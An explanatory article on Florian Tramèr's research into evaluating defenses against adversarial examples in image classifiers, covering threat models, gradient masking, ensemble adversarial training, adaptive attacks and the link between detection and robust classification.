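# Florian Tramèr's work on testing defenses against adversarial examples

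## What a robustness claim says and how it is tested

Florian Tramèr is a computer scientist at ETH Zurich who works on the security and privacy of machine learning. His two best-known papers on adversarial examples (inputs changed slightly to make a model get them wrong) date from his doctoral years at Stanford. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (ICLR 2018) showed that a model trained on attacks that take little compute can learn to weaken the attack instead of becoming robust. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues circumvented all thirteen published defenses they examined. Tramèr finished his doctorate under the cryptographer Dan Boneh in 2021 with the thesis *Measuring and enhancing the security of machine learning*. That September, the ETH Board announced his appointment as a tenure-track assistant professor in *22 new professors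 appointed at ETH Zurich and EPFL*. According to his curriculum vitae, he took up the post in 2022 after a year at Google Brain.

Both papers are about testing defenses. A defense is any change to a model, its training or its inputs that is meant to make adversarial examples harder to find. A paper that proposes a defense usually reports a figure such as "47% accuracy under attack", but this means little unless the reader knows what the attacker could do.

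### The parts of a claim

Anyone who claims that a model is robust has to state the model, the threat model, the perturbation budget and the robust accuracy. The threat model describes what the attacker knows, may change and wants to achieve. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change allowed. Most of the work here measures change with the ℓ∞ norm, so ε is the most that any single pixel value may change. The ℓ2 norm instead measures the Euclidean length of the change. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack.

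A defense's measured accuracy can change greatly with the attacker's budget alone. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) attacked a defense by Aleksander Mądry and colleagues on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small color photographs in ten classes. With pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, the model kept 47% accuracy at a budget of ε = 0.031. At ε = 0.015, the same method gives over 70%. Each figure applies only to the budget at which it was measured. Robustness under one norm also carries over only partly to another, so a model trained against ℓ∞ changes may still fail when the attacker has an ℓ2 budget.

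In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's architecture, its weights and how the defense works. If the defense makes random choices, the attacker knows their distribution but not their outcomes. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the weights, and either queries the model and studies its answers or builds adversarial examples on a substitute model and tries them on the real one. The second method, called a transfer attack, works because an input that fools one network often fools another, even one with a different architecture and different training data. A white-box attacker can also use both methods, so a claim of white-box robustness is strictly stronger than a claim of black-box robustness.

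A robustness claim also depends on the attacker's goal. For a model *f* and an image *x* with true class *y*, an untargeted attack succeeds if the model assigns the altered image *x′* any wrong class, *f*(*x′*) ≠ *y*. A targeted attack has to produce one chosen wrong class *t*. A model that resists every untargeted attack also resists every targeted one, so defenders normally report the untargeted result. Athalye and colleagues preferred targeted attacks on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, because an untargeted attack can succeed there by confusing a German shepherd with a Doberman, which does not show much.

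Testers have to evaluate a robustness claim under the conditions it states. It is often easy to fool a model with a barely visible change that exceeds the stated budget, but doing so does not disprove the claim. Athalye and colleagues therefore attacked each defense under the threat model its authors had chosen, so a successful attack showed that the original evaluation was inadequate.

### A linear example

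It is easiest to see why tiny changes can overturn a confident answer in a linear classifier. Suppose the classifier computes a score *w·x + b* for an image *x* and answers "cat" when the score is positive. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels in three colors, so *x* has 3,072 values. Suppose also that each weight in *w* is either 0.01 or −0.01, with some of each, and that a certain picture of a cat scores 0.9.

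An attacker with a budget of ε = 8/255 (about 0.031) lowers each value whose weight is positive and raises each value whose weight is negative. Every one of these changes pushes the score down by 0.01 × 8/255, and together they come to

$$\varepsilon \lVert w \rVert_1 = \tfrac{8}{255} \times 3072 \times 0.01 \approx 0.96,$$

where ‖*w*‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of the weights. The score drops from 0.9 to about −0.06 and the cat is gone. (This ignores pixels already so close to black or white that they cannot move the full distance.) With a budget of 7/255 the shift would be only 0.84 and the answer would survive.

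Random noise that moves each value up or down by 8/255 with equal probability typically shifts the score by about 0.017, some 55 times less than the attack does, because most of the changes cancel. So a model that random noise barely affects can still be easy to fool with an attack.

For a linear model, this calculation also gives the exact robust accuracy. No attack within the budget can move the score by more than ε‖*w*‖₁, so we only need to compare each image's margin with that number. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues argued in 2014 that deep networks have adversarial examples because they behave in a largely linear way, but a deep network's slope still changes from one input to another, so the same calculation is not exact and the attacker has to search for a perturbation that works.

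### How attackers search

The search follows the gradient of a loss function *L*(*x*, *y*), a number that should be high when the model gets *x* wrong. The usual starting point is the cross-entropy loss, which grows as the model gives less probability to the true class. In training, an engineer uses the gradient to change the weights so that the loss falls, whereas an attacker holds the weights fixed and uses the gradient to change the pixels so that the loss rises.

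The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this once, at full budget:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x, y)).$$

On the linear classifier above, FGSM is exactly the attack described, and no attack is stronger. On a deep network it is weak, because the slope at *x* may poorly predict the loss a full step away. Nicholas Carlini, a co-author of both attack papers named so far, points out in *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses* (2018) that FGSM's inventors meant it to demonstrate linearity, never to be a serious test of robustness.

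Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps instead. It starts at a random point within the budget and repeats

$$x_{i+1} = \mathrm{Proj}_B\big(x_i + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x_i} L(x_i, y))\big),$$

where α is the step size and *B* is the set of all images within ε of the original. The projection returns any step that has gone too far to *B*; under the ℓ∞ norm it simply clips each pixel value to the permitted range. A related family of attacks by Carlini and David Wagner turns the problem around and looks for the smallest change that fools the model, charging a price for distance and adjusting the price by binary search.

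The number of attack steps needed depends on the defense. Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000. Carlini recommends 1,000 as a safe start, with at least ten random starting points, reasoning that no sensible threat model describes an attacker who can run 100 steps but not 1,000.

PGD also supplies the best-known defense. Ordinary training picks weights θ that minimize the average loss on the training data. Adversarial training minimizes the average loss after an attacker has done the worst possible:

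$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(x + \delta, y; \theta) \Big].$$

In practice, an attack approximates the inner maximum for each batch of images, and then an ordinary training step adjusts the weights so that the model classifies the attacked images correctly. Mądry and colleagues used PGD as the attack. FGSM needs much less computation, but it approximates the maximum well only where the loss is close to linear. The problem described in Tramèr's 2018 paper arises from this limitation.

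### When the gradient misleads

All of these attacks depend on a useful gradient, so a defense can defeat them by making the gradient misleading, even though adversarial examples still exist. This is called gradient masking. It can arise during training, when the gradient comes to point the wrong way close to each image but nothing changes farther away. Other defenses mask gradients because of how they are built, and Athalye and colleagues coined the term "obfuscated gradients" for these.

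Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of *l* bits, where bit *k* is 1 if the value exceeds *k*/*l*. With ten levels, 0.53 and 0.57 produce the same bits. Because a small enough change usually leaves the bits the same, the derivative is zero almost everywhere and PGD has no direction to follow. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 can still flip a bit by raising 0.57 just past 0.6.

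The remedy is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the image forward through the real defense, steps and all, but computes the gradient as if a smooth function stood in place of the broken part. Many defenses put a preprocessor *p* in front of the classifier, for instance a filter that removes noise, and its output stays close to its input. Then the identity function will do as the stand-in:

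$$\nabla_x f(p(x)) \big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_z f(z) \big|_{z=p(\hat{x})}.$$

Each gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack tends to need more steps, but over many steps the errors matter little. The attack still has to run the real defense on the forward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used the stand-in on both passes, the attack failed altogether against one defense and was many times less effective against another.

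Randomness spoils gradients in a different way. If a defense randomly resizes the image before each prediction, say, a gradient from one draw describes a network that the attacker will probably not meet again. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over *n* independent draws *r*₁, …, *r*ₙ of the defense's random choices:

$$\hat{g}(x) = \frac{\nabla_x f(x; r_1) + \dots + \nabla_x f(x; r_n)}{n},$$

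where *f*(*x*; *r*) is the model's output when the random choices come out as *r*. This average estimates the gradient of the expected output, and PGD can follow it like any other gradient.

Some defenses also run a long optimization loop on the input before classifying it, and gradients through such a loop vanish or explode. The attacker can avoid this by writing the image as *x = h*(*z*), where *h* is a smooth function whose outputs the loop leaves unchanged. The attacker then searches over *z* and can leave the loop out of the gradient calculation.

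### One success refutes, a failure only bounds

Let *R* be the true robust accuracy at a given budget: the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and for which no adversarial example exists within ε. Nobody can measure *R* directly on a large network, because that would mean checking every possible change. What a tester measures is *R*_A, the accuracy under some attack A. The attack may miss adversarial examples that exist, and it cannot find any that don't, so

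$$R \le R_A$$

for every attack. If a paper claims 60% and someone else's attack brings the model down to 20%, the claim is false, and it doesn't matter how many earlier attacks failed. If the new attack also stops at 60%, the true figure may still be anywhere from 0 to 60%. As Athalye and colleagues put it, a breaker has to demonstrate one way past a defense, while the defender has to show that no attack can succeed. Only a mathematical proof gives a bound from below, and most defenses come without one.

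The bound is only as good as the effort put into the attack. Surviving a static attack, one fixed in advance without regard to the defense, is very little evidence of robustness. Carlini explains why with a cipher. Suppose someone encrypts messages by moving each letter 13 places along the alphabet, and an attacker reads them by moving the letters back. If the designer switches to 14 places, the old attack fails every time, but the new cipher is exactly as bad as the old one. A defense therefore has to be tested with an adaptive attack, which is designed against that particular defense by someone who knows how it works. Carlini adds that well over half of more than 200 defense papers had already "solved" the static problem. It is also unfair to compare a new defense's 90% under static attacks with an older one's 10% under adaptive attacks, though Carlini found this to be the most common comparison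 in the literature.

A reader can sometimes tell from the published numbers alone that a bound is loose. An attacker with more options should never do worse, so white-box attacks should beat black-box ones and PGD should beat FGSM. A larger budget should never lower the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches the stated goal. With no limit on the change, that rate has to reach 100%, since the attacker could replace the picture with one of something else. And if sampling 100,000 random points within the budget finds an adversarial example that the gradient attack missed, the gradient attack isn't working. Failing any of these checks is good evidence that the attack is faulty, but passing them all is weaker evidence that it is sound. Athalye and colleagues caution that such checks may not catch every case of gradient masking.

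### From static to adaptive tests

Researchers took some years to act on this. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner examined ten methods for detecting adversarial examples and got past all ten. Such methods try to reject suspicious inputs instead of classifying them correctly. According to a later count by Tramèr and colleagues, almost none of the defenses published by then had been tested against an adaptive attack.

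The following year Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined the nine ICLR 2018 papers that claimed white-box robustness without proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. BPDA, EOT and the change of variables broke six of these completely and one in part. Thermometer encoding and three other defenses fell to 0% accuracy, and two more fell to 5% and 9%. These figures are for the defenses alone, though several of the papers also proposed adding adversarial training. The partly broken defense, designed for handwritten digits, kept 55% accuracy. Its underlying principle offers no protection in theory, but imperfections in the actual system kept the theoretically optimal attack from working. The 55% is therefore an upper bound on robustness that may reflect the limits of the attack more than the strength of the model. The two defenses whose claims survived were both forms of adversarial training.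 Tramèr's own ICLR paper was not among the nine because it claimed only black-box security.

About a third of defenses had faced adaptive attacks by 2018, and nearly all had by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen of these better-tested defenses, all accepted at ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS, and none kept its reported accuracy under their attacks.

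## Telling a robust model from one that only weakens the attack

Adversarial training needs a fresh attack on every batch of images, so the cost of the attack matters. To train on ImageNet, Alexey Kurakin and colleagues at Google Brain used a cheap single-step attack called Step-LL. It works like FGSM, but moves the image toward the class *y*_LL that the model considers least likely:

$$x' = x - \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x, y_{LL})).$$

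They trained Inception v3, a standard image classifier, this way with budgets of up to 16/256. An ordinary Inception v3 misclassifies 22.0% of unaltered test images and 69.6% after a white-box Step-LL attack at the full budget. The adversarially trained version also misclassifies 22.0% of unaltered images, but only 26.6% under attack. Multi-step attacks still fooled it, but they rarely transferred from one network to another, so Kurakin and colleagues concluded that the model should withstand black-box attackers. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) showed that the model is vulnerable to black-box attacks and that much of its apparent robustness came from a weakened attack.

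### Two ways to reach a low training loss

Adversarial training is supposed to minimize the worst loss within the budget. With a single-step attack such as FGSM, it minimizes the loss at one point instead:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \big[ L(x_{\mathrm{FGSM}}, y; \theta) \big].$$

A flexible enough network can make this quantity small in two very different ways. It can be robust, so that no change within the budget causes a high loss:

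$$L(x_{\mathrm{FGSM}}, y) \approx \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(x + \delta, y) \approx 0.$$

Or the attack can simply miss the changes that cause a high loss:

$$L(x_{\mathrm{FGSM}}, y) \ll \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(x + \delta, y).$$

Tramèr and colleagues call the model that meets this last condition a degenerate minimum. It exists because the attack uses the gradient of the model being trained. An update to the weights can lower the loss at *x*_FGSM by correcting the model's answer there or by changing the gradient's direction so that *x*_FGSM lands somewhere harmless, and the training objective does not favor either one.

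Suppose brightening a pixel by the full budget would raise the loss a lot, but brightening it by a tiny amount would lower the loss slightly. The gradient at the original image then points toward darkening the pixel, so a full-size step goes the wrong way. This is the form of gradient masking that arises during training.

Attacks computed on the adversarially trained model work less well on other networks. Step-LL examples computed on an ordinary Inception v3 gave Inception v4 an error rate of 39.2%, but those computed on the adversarially trained version gave it only 31.1%. Ordinary overfitting doesn't explain this drop, because if the model had only learned to recognize its training attacks, those attacks should still work as well on other networks.

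### Checking for the degenerate minimum

The paper's experiments can be turned into four checks, each comparing the adversarially trained model with an ordinary model of the same architecture. The numbers below are for Inception v3 on ImageNet.

1. Divide the loss that the single-step attack reaches by the loss that a strong iterative attack reaches. On 1,000 test images the average share was 19% for the ordinary model and 7% after adversarial training. The iterative attack may itself miss the maximum, so the true shares could be lower.
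2. Compute the cosine similarity between the single-step and the multi-step perturbation. It fell from 0.13 to 0.02. Since even the ordinary model scores low, the number means little without that baseline. Measure the size of the gradient too, because a very flat loss would also leave an attack without a useful direction. Here the average gradient norm rose from 0.10 to 0.17, which rules that out.
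3. Craft the same single-step attack on other networks and transfer it. Examples from Inception v4 caused 36.3% errors on the adversarially trained model, against 26.6% for the white-box attack. An attacker who knew the weights did worse than one who didn't. On the ordinary model, the white-box attack was far ahead, at 69.6% against 43.8%.
4. Take a small random step before computing the gradient. This raised the error of the adversarially trained model from 26.6% to 64.8%, and that of the ordinary model from 69.6% to 80.0%.

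The attack in the fourth check is R+FGSM, or R+Step-LL when it aims at the least likely class. In its FGSM form it is

$$x' = x + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\mathcal{N}(0, I)), \qquad x_{\mathrm{adv}} = x' + (\varepsilon - \alpha) \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x'} L(x', y)),$$

where α, the size of the random step, is smaller than ε. The random step takes the image out of the small region where the gradient misleads, and the two steps together stay within the budget. The attack still computes only one gradient.

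Adding a random step to FGSM should weaken the attack. Tramèr and colleagues set α = ε/2, so the two moves at each pixel either add up to ε or cancel, leaving roughly half the pixel values unchanged. On a linear classifier, this would shift the score about half as far as FGSM does. So when the random step makes the attack stronger, the loss near the image must be far from linear. The ordinary networks also became easier to fool, so some increase is normal, but a jump of 38 percentage points is abnormally large.

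A two-step version of Step-LL caused an error rate of 58.3% on the adversarially trained Inception v3, compared with 64.8% for a random step followed by one gradient step. For this model, a random first step therefore worked better than following the gradient at the original image. On the ordinary model, the two-step attack caused more errors, 86.3% compared with 80.0%.

A tester who relies on only one of these comparisons can miss masking. An adversarially trained Inception ResNet v2, a larger network, also showed masking. The single-step attack reached 8% of the strong attack's loss on it, against 17% on the ordinary model, and transferred examples did better than the white-box attack (31.0% against 21.4%). But the two-step attack did better than the randomized one (41.6% against 37.5%), so that comparison alone would not have revealed the masking.

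Tramèr and colleagues also counted how many mutually perpendicular perturbations, all aligned with the gradient, fooled the model on each image, searching for up to 100. On the adversarially trained Inception v3, at budgets of 10/256 and above, they found none for about 80% of the images and 90 or more for most of the rest, a split that an average over all images would hide.

The effect also appeared on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with one exception. The random step did not strengthen the attack on a small network trained with randomly dropped input pixels (11.1% errors with the step, 11.6% without). When the researchers retrained the same architecture without dropping pixels, the random step raised the error from 4.3% to 40.6%. Presumably the dropped pixels varied the attacks enough during training to make masking harder. The researchers did not try this on ImageNet, where earlier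 work had found that dropping inputs greatly reduces accuracy.

### Attacks that the trained model cannot weaken

The proposed remedy, ensemble adversarial training, generates some of its adversarial examples using other networks that are already trained and stay fixed. Training the new model cannot change those networks' gradients, so it cannot weaken those examples. Because adversarial examples often transfer between models, these examples are still reasonably strong against the new model.

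In the ImageNet experiments, the researchers replaced half of the images in each training batch with Step-LL examples, computed on either the current model or one of the fixed networks. They trained one Inception v3 with two fixed networks, another with three, and an Inception ResNet v2 with two. To test black-box robustness, they used five methods, including PGD, to attack three networks that had played no part in training, both individually and together. They then transferred the resulting examples to the trained models and reported the highest error among the 20 attacks. All figures in the table are error rates, with an attack budget of 16/256.

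| Model | Unaltered images | White-box Step-LL | Worst transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Inception v3, adversarial training | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Inception v3, ensemble with two networks | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Inception v3, ensemble with three networks | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ordinary | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
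| Inception ResNet v2, adversarial training | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ensemble | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

Black-box errors fell clearly for both architectures, and ordinary accuracy dropped slightly. Adding a third network improved accuracy against transferred attacks by only 0.6 points, while errors on white-box Step-LL attacks rose by 13 points because the model trained less often on attacks against itself. Tramèr and colleagues took this as a sign that the benefit comes mainly from separating the attacks from the model being trained, and less from the variety of attacks.

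Masking also decreased. The loss from the single-step attack, as a share of the loss from the strong attack, rose from 7% to 13% and 18% in the two Inception v3 models, and the two-step attack again beat the randomized one. But the models were still weak against white-box attacks. Multi-step attacks and R+Step-LL caused about as many errors as on the earlier adversarially trained model, where R+Step-LL had produced a 64.8% error rate. The claim of robustness was therefore limited to black-box attacks.

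The Inception ResNet v2 then served as a baseline in a competition at NIPS 2017 (now NeurIPS). Competitors submitted attacks that could not query the defenses, and each defense's score was its average accuracy over all attacks. The model came first among 70 submissions in the first development round, scoring 95.3% to the runner-up's 89.9%. The images were deliberately easy, and the model classified 97.9% of them correctly without any attack.

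After that round the researchers released the model, so other teams could attack it with full knowledge of its weights. Most of the top final entries built on it. The eventual winner, which used a different technique to remove adversarial noise, also averaged 95.3%, but its accuracy fell to 11.8% under some attacks. The entry with the best worst-case accuracy randomly altered images before passing them to the released model, and it kept at least 53.6% accuracy against every attack.

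### How the black-box claim fared

To say something about future attacks, Tramèr and colleagues borrowed a theorem from the study of domain adaptation, where a model trains on data from some sources and faces data from another. Let *A*₁, …, *A*ₖ be the attacks in training, *A\** a future attack and *H* the family of possible models. With probability at least 1 − *p* over *N* training examples, every model *h* in *H* satisfies

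$$|\hat{R}(h) - R^*(h)| \le \mathrm{disc}_H + 2R_N(H) + O\Big(\sqrt{\tfrac{\ln(1/p)}{N}}\Big),$$

where *R̂* is the average loss on the training attacks and *R\** the expected loss under the future attack. The term *R*_N(*H*) measures how flexible the model family is. It shrinks as *N* grows, and so does the final term, but the discrepancy does not:

$$\mathrm{disc}_H = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \sup_{h_1, h_2 \in H} \Big| \Pr_{A_i}[h_1(x') = h_2(x')] - \Pr_{A^*}[h_1(x') = h_2(x')] \Big|.$$

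The discrepancy compares how often two models agree on examples from a training attack with how often they agree on examples from the future attack, using the pair for which the difference is largest. If the future attack resembles the training attacks, the discrepancy is small and robustness carries over to the future attack. In the paper's informal version, the error stays bounded as long as the future attacker is not "much stronger" on average than the training attackers. No one can check this condition in advance, since it depends on an attack that does not exist yet. For a very flexible family of models, the discrepancy can be close to 1, which makes the bound useless.

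The most successful transferred attacks in the 2017 tests were single-step, because the iterative attacks available then did not transfer well, so iterative attacks that transferred better were an obvious next test. Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019), in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, argued that defended networks rely on different parts of an image than ordinary networks do, so an attack fitted closely to an ordinary network transfers poorly to a defended one. They optimized each perturbation to work on many slightly shifted copies of the image, in practice by blurring the gradient before each step. With the same four source networks, FGSM fooled the ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 on 13.4% of images, while their best method, which added momentum and random resizing, fooled it on 78.0%.

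In *Skip Connections Matter* (2020), Wu, Wang and colleagues reached almost the same rate without a source network that shared the target's architecture. Many networks contain skip connections, shortcuts that carry a signal past a block of layers. When they computed the gradient, they scaled down the part that passes through the blocks, so that a larger share of it came through the shortcuts. Combined with the method of Dong and colleagues and run on three source networks, this attack fooled the ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 on 77.75% of images, compared with 23.49% for plain PGD on the same source networks. It fooled the two ensemble-trained Inception v3 models on 87.65% and 85.11% of images.

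These attacks kept to essentially the same budget and never used the target's weights, so they fell within the threat model of the original claim. They did not contradict the theorem, because it covers only attacks that are "not much stronger", which excludes an attack more than three times as successful as plain PGD. The theorem therefore offered no protection against them.

Tramèr and colleagues recorded this in a section they added to their paper in April 2020. They reported that the attack by Wu and colleagues cut the accuracy of their own best model to 22%. They maintained that ensemble adversarial training still helps somewhat against the newer attacks. This is consistent with the results from Wu and colleagues, whose best attack on the undefended Inception ResNet v2 succeeded 88% of the time. Tramèr and colleagues also wrote that multi-step adversarial training, which other researchers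 had by then scaled up to ImageNet, had superseded ensemble adversarial training against both white-box and black-box attacks.

### Single-step training with better tuning

The April 2020 addition also mentions a result it describes as surprising. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) showed that single-step training can produce a robust model after all. They trained on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 and tested with 50 steps of PGD from ten random starts. FGSM training from the original image gave 0% robust accuracy. When they started each training attack at a random point within the budget and used a step of 10/255, robust accuracy was 46.06%. With a step of 16/255, it was 0% again. Multi-step training with the same speed-ups reached 50.69% but took 69 minutes instead of 12.

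Tramèr and colleagues had tried something similar on MNIST, training a model on R+FGSM examples. It classified over 90% of R+FGSM examples correctly, but only 18.0% of examples from a 20-step PGD attack. Wong and colleagues repeated this kind of training with ten random seeds. Robust accuracy averaged 34.58% with a standard deviation of 36 points, so a single run could have given a very different result. When they used their own random start and a full-size step, the average was 86.21% and the standard deviation was 0.75 points.

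Because these models were trained with a weak attack, Wong and colleagues also used a method that does not depend on attacks. For small MNIST networks, they computed exactly how many images have no adversarial example within the budget. At a budget of 0.1, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, this was 96.8% of images after single-step training and 96.7% after PGD training, which rules out the degenerate minimum for these networks at that budget. The calculation was too large for the CIFAR-10 models, so the evidence for their robustness comes only from PGD tests.

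The tuning works only over a limited range. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, found that on CIFAR-10 the random start raised the largest workable budget from 6/255 to 9/255, and that robust accuracy was back to 0% at 10/255. They argued that the random start helps because it makes the average perturbation smaller, and a linear approximation is more accurate over a shorter distance. Wong and colleagues had instead credited the more varied perturbations that random starts produce, but PGD training worked just as well when Andriushchenko and Flammarion removed that variety by forcing every pixel change to the full budget. Plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 and no randomness also did about as well as the randomized version (45.35% against 45.60%, when they stopped both runs before any collapse).

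They also recorded the collapse as it happened. Within about one epoch, around epoch 23 of one FGSM training run, accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. Anyone watching only FGSM accuracy would have seen a sudden improvement. Over the same period, the average cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the budget fell from 0.95 to 0.05. Wong and colleagues, who named this "catastrophic overfitting", detect it by running a five-step PGD attack on one batch of training images after each epoch and stopping when accuracy suddenly drops. In a run that otherwise ended at 0% robust accuracy, stopping early kept it at 38.86%, though accuracy on unaltered images was 71% instead of 85%.

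## Building an attack for a particular defense

Tramèr and colleagues wanted to show why the adaptive attacks in the thirteen defense papers had missed so many weaknesses. They chose the defenses for teaching, to cover a wide range of strategies, so the failure of all thirteen is not an estimate of how often published defenses fail. They also released their attack code and corresponded with the defenses' authors.

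Tramèr and colleagues needed only existing attack tools, such as PGD, BPDA and EOT, but they had to work out how to fit them to each defense. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defenses, and they concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. Other researchers have since disputed that conclusion.

### From reading the code to a working attack

The work is a loop, and simplicity is the general rule. The paper's six themes, in italics below, fit into its steps.

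1. Read the paper, then the code wherever the paper leaves something unclear. The tester needs to know everything that happens between the input and the final decision, in order to *attack the full defense* or a smooth function close to it.
2. Form hypotheses about why the original attack failed. Often one component does most of the work, and it pays to *target the important parts*.
3. Try the simplest attack that could succeed, usually PGD on the whole model. Every extra term in the loss brings a weight to tune and another place to make a mistake.
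4. Diagnose the failure. If the loss rises but the model keeps answering correctly, the loss is probably wrong. If the loss does not rise, the optimization is the problem.
5. Rebuild the loss. *Simplify the objective* where possible, and *make the loss consistent*, so that a higher value always means a stronger attack.
6. *Try different ways of optimizing it*, such as more steps, more restarts or an attack that uses no gradients. Then go back to the hypotheses.

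The remaining theme, *use a strong attack for adversarial training*, concerns defenses that add adversarial training to another mechanism. If the attack used in training is weak against the combined system, the model may learn very little from it.

Even the standard cross-entropy loss is not consistent. Suppose a classifier with ten classes gives the true class a probability of 0.40 and spreads the rest evenly. Its answer is correct, and the loss is −ln 0.40 ≈ 0.92. If the true class instead gets 0.45 and one wrong class gets 0.55, the attack has succeeded, but the loss is only 0.80. The largest wrong-class logit minus the true-class logit is consistent, because it is positive exactly when the model is wrong.

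An attacker can form a first hypothesis from a defense's published results. Tramèr and colleagues examined one evaluation that reported accuracy near 40% at ε = 0.5. With pixel values from 0 to 1, an attacker with that budget can turn every image the same flat gray, so no classifier can do better than chance, which is 10% for ten equally common classes. They also found an attack that failed even with no limit on how much it could change the image, and an adaptive attack that did no better than a static one. If adapting the attack doesn't improve it, the adaptation probably doesn't address whatever made the static attack fail.

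### The Odds are Odd

The hardest part of building an attack is often working out what the defense measures. In *The Odds are Odd*, Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) proposed a detector that adds random noise to an image and measures how the logits change. They had found that noise tends to move an adversarial example's logits back toward its true class, while a natural image's logits move in no particular direction.

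Let *f*_y(*x*) be the logit of the predicted class *y*, *f*_z(*x*) that of another class *z*, and η the noise. Before standardization, the detection score is

$$s_z(x) = \big[f_y(x) - f_z(x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_\eta\big[f_y(x+\eta) - f_z(x+\eta)\big].$$

The first bracket is the model's confidence in *y* over *z*, and the second is the same confidence under noise. The detector standardizes the score for each pair of classes and flags the image if the standardized score exceeds a threshold for any *z*.

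A made-up example shows how this catches ordinary attacks. The threshold is 4, and noise lowers a natural image's confidence from 10 to 8, so the image scores 2 and passes. An attack that looks for the smallest possible change stops just past the decision boundary, with a confidence of perhaps 0.5. Noise lowers that to −5, and the score of 5.5 is over the threshold because the confidence under noise is so low. PGD keeps going and raises the confidence to 60. Even if noise lowers it only to 45, the score is 15, which is over the threshold because the initial confidence is so high.

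Roth and colleagues detected 99.1% of PGD examples on their largest CIFAR-10 network at a budget of 8/255. They also tested an attacker who knew about the defense and averaged the PGD loss over 100 noisy copies of the image. Detection dropped to 71.4%, with 4.5% of clean images flagged by mistake. This attack makes the example more robust to noise but does nothing to keep the confidence at a normal level.

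Tramèr and colleagues dealt with the confidence term first. They took a clean image *x*_t from another class and searched within the budget for an *x′* with the same logits:

$$\min_{x'} \; \lVert f(x') - f(x_t) \rVert_2^2.$$

An example that matches a clean image's logits is misclassified with ordinary confidence. Matching logits therefore replaces two competing goals, fooling the classifier and fooling the detector, with one. Detection fell to 17% in one configuration and 10% in another. Also averaging over the noise with EOT reduced detection to 0%.

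Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, had already found much the same attack. They matched the average logits of all clean images in the target class, with and without noise, rather than the logits of one clean image. At a 5% false positive rate, the defense detected at most 2.2% of these attacks at each of four noise levels, compared with 48.8% to 88.2% of noise-averaging attacks. They also trained a neural network to detect attacks from the same logits. At the smallest noise level and a 1% false positive rate, it caught more of the adaptive, noise-averaged attacks (99.2%) than of the static ones (97.8%). Retraining the detector on logit-matching examples raised detection of them to 62.7%, but an attack aimed at the new detector reduced the detection rate to 1.7%.

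### What a detection claim implies

Papers that propose detectors are hard to judge without an established baseline. Tramèr (2021) provided one in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* by proving that any robust detector can be turned into a classifier that is robust to perturbations half as large.

A detector is robust on an image *x* at distance ε if it classifies *x* correctly and, for every altered image within ε of *x*, either gives the right class or rejects the image. A detector can be turned into a classifier that never rejects. If the detector accepts an input *x̂*, the classifier returns the detector's answer. If the detector rejects *x̂*, the classifier searches all points within ε/2 of *x̂* for one that the detector accepts, and returns the class the detector gives that point.

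Suppose an attacker has moved *x* by at most ε/2 to get *x̂*. The search will always find a point, because *x* itself is within ε/2 of *x̂* and the detector accepts it. Any point the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from *x*, by the triangle inequality, and within that distance the detector accepts only points it classifies correctly. The classifier's answer is therefore correct. Similarly, in coding theory, a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

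This classifier is impractical because the search is intractable for a deep network. But it needs no more training data than the detector did, and Tramèr points to evidence that a lack of training data limits robust classification more than a lack of computing power does. If that is right, a claim that a detector is robust at ε should be about as surprising as a claim that a classifier is equally accurate at ε/2.

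For 12 of 14 published detectors, the implied classifier would have far outperformed the best one known in 2021. David Miller and colleagues, for example, reported results on CIFAR-10 that imply at least 75% robust accuracy with detection at an ℓ2 budget of 2.9. The best classifier had 30% robust accuracy at 1.45. Jayaram Raghuram and colleagues ran adaptive tests of their detector on handwritten digits at an ℓ2 budget of 8.9. That is more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker can swap one for the other.

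A detector can pass this check and still fail. *The Odds are Odd* was one of the two that passed, with an implied robust accuracy of 66% against 79% for the best classifier, but its detection rate went to zero. The argument also assumes that unlimited computation at test time would not help much, which nobody has proved. Defenses with mathematical guarantees offer some indirect support. One such classifier had 39% robust accuracy at 4/255, and a separately developed detector had 37% at 8/255, close to what the theorem and its converse would suggest.

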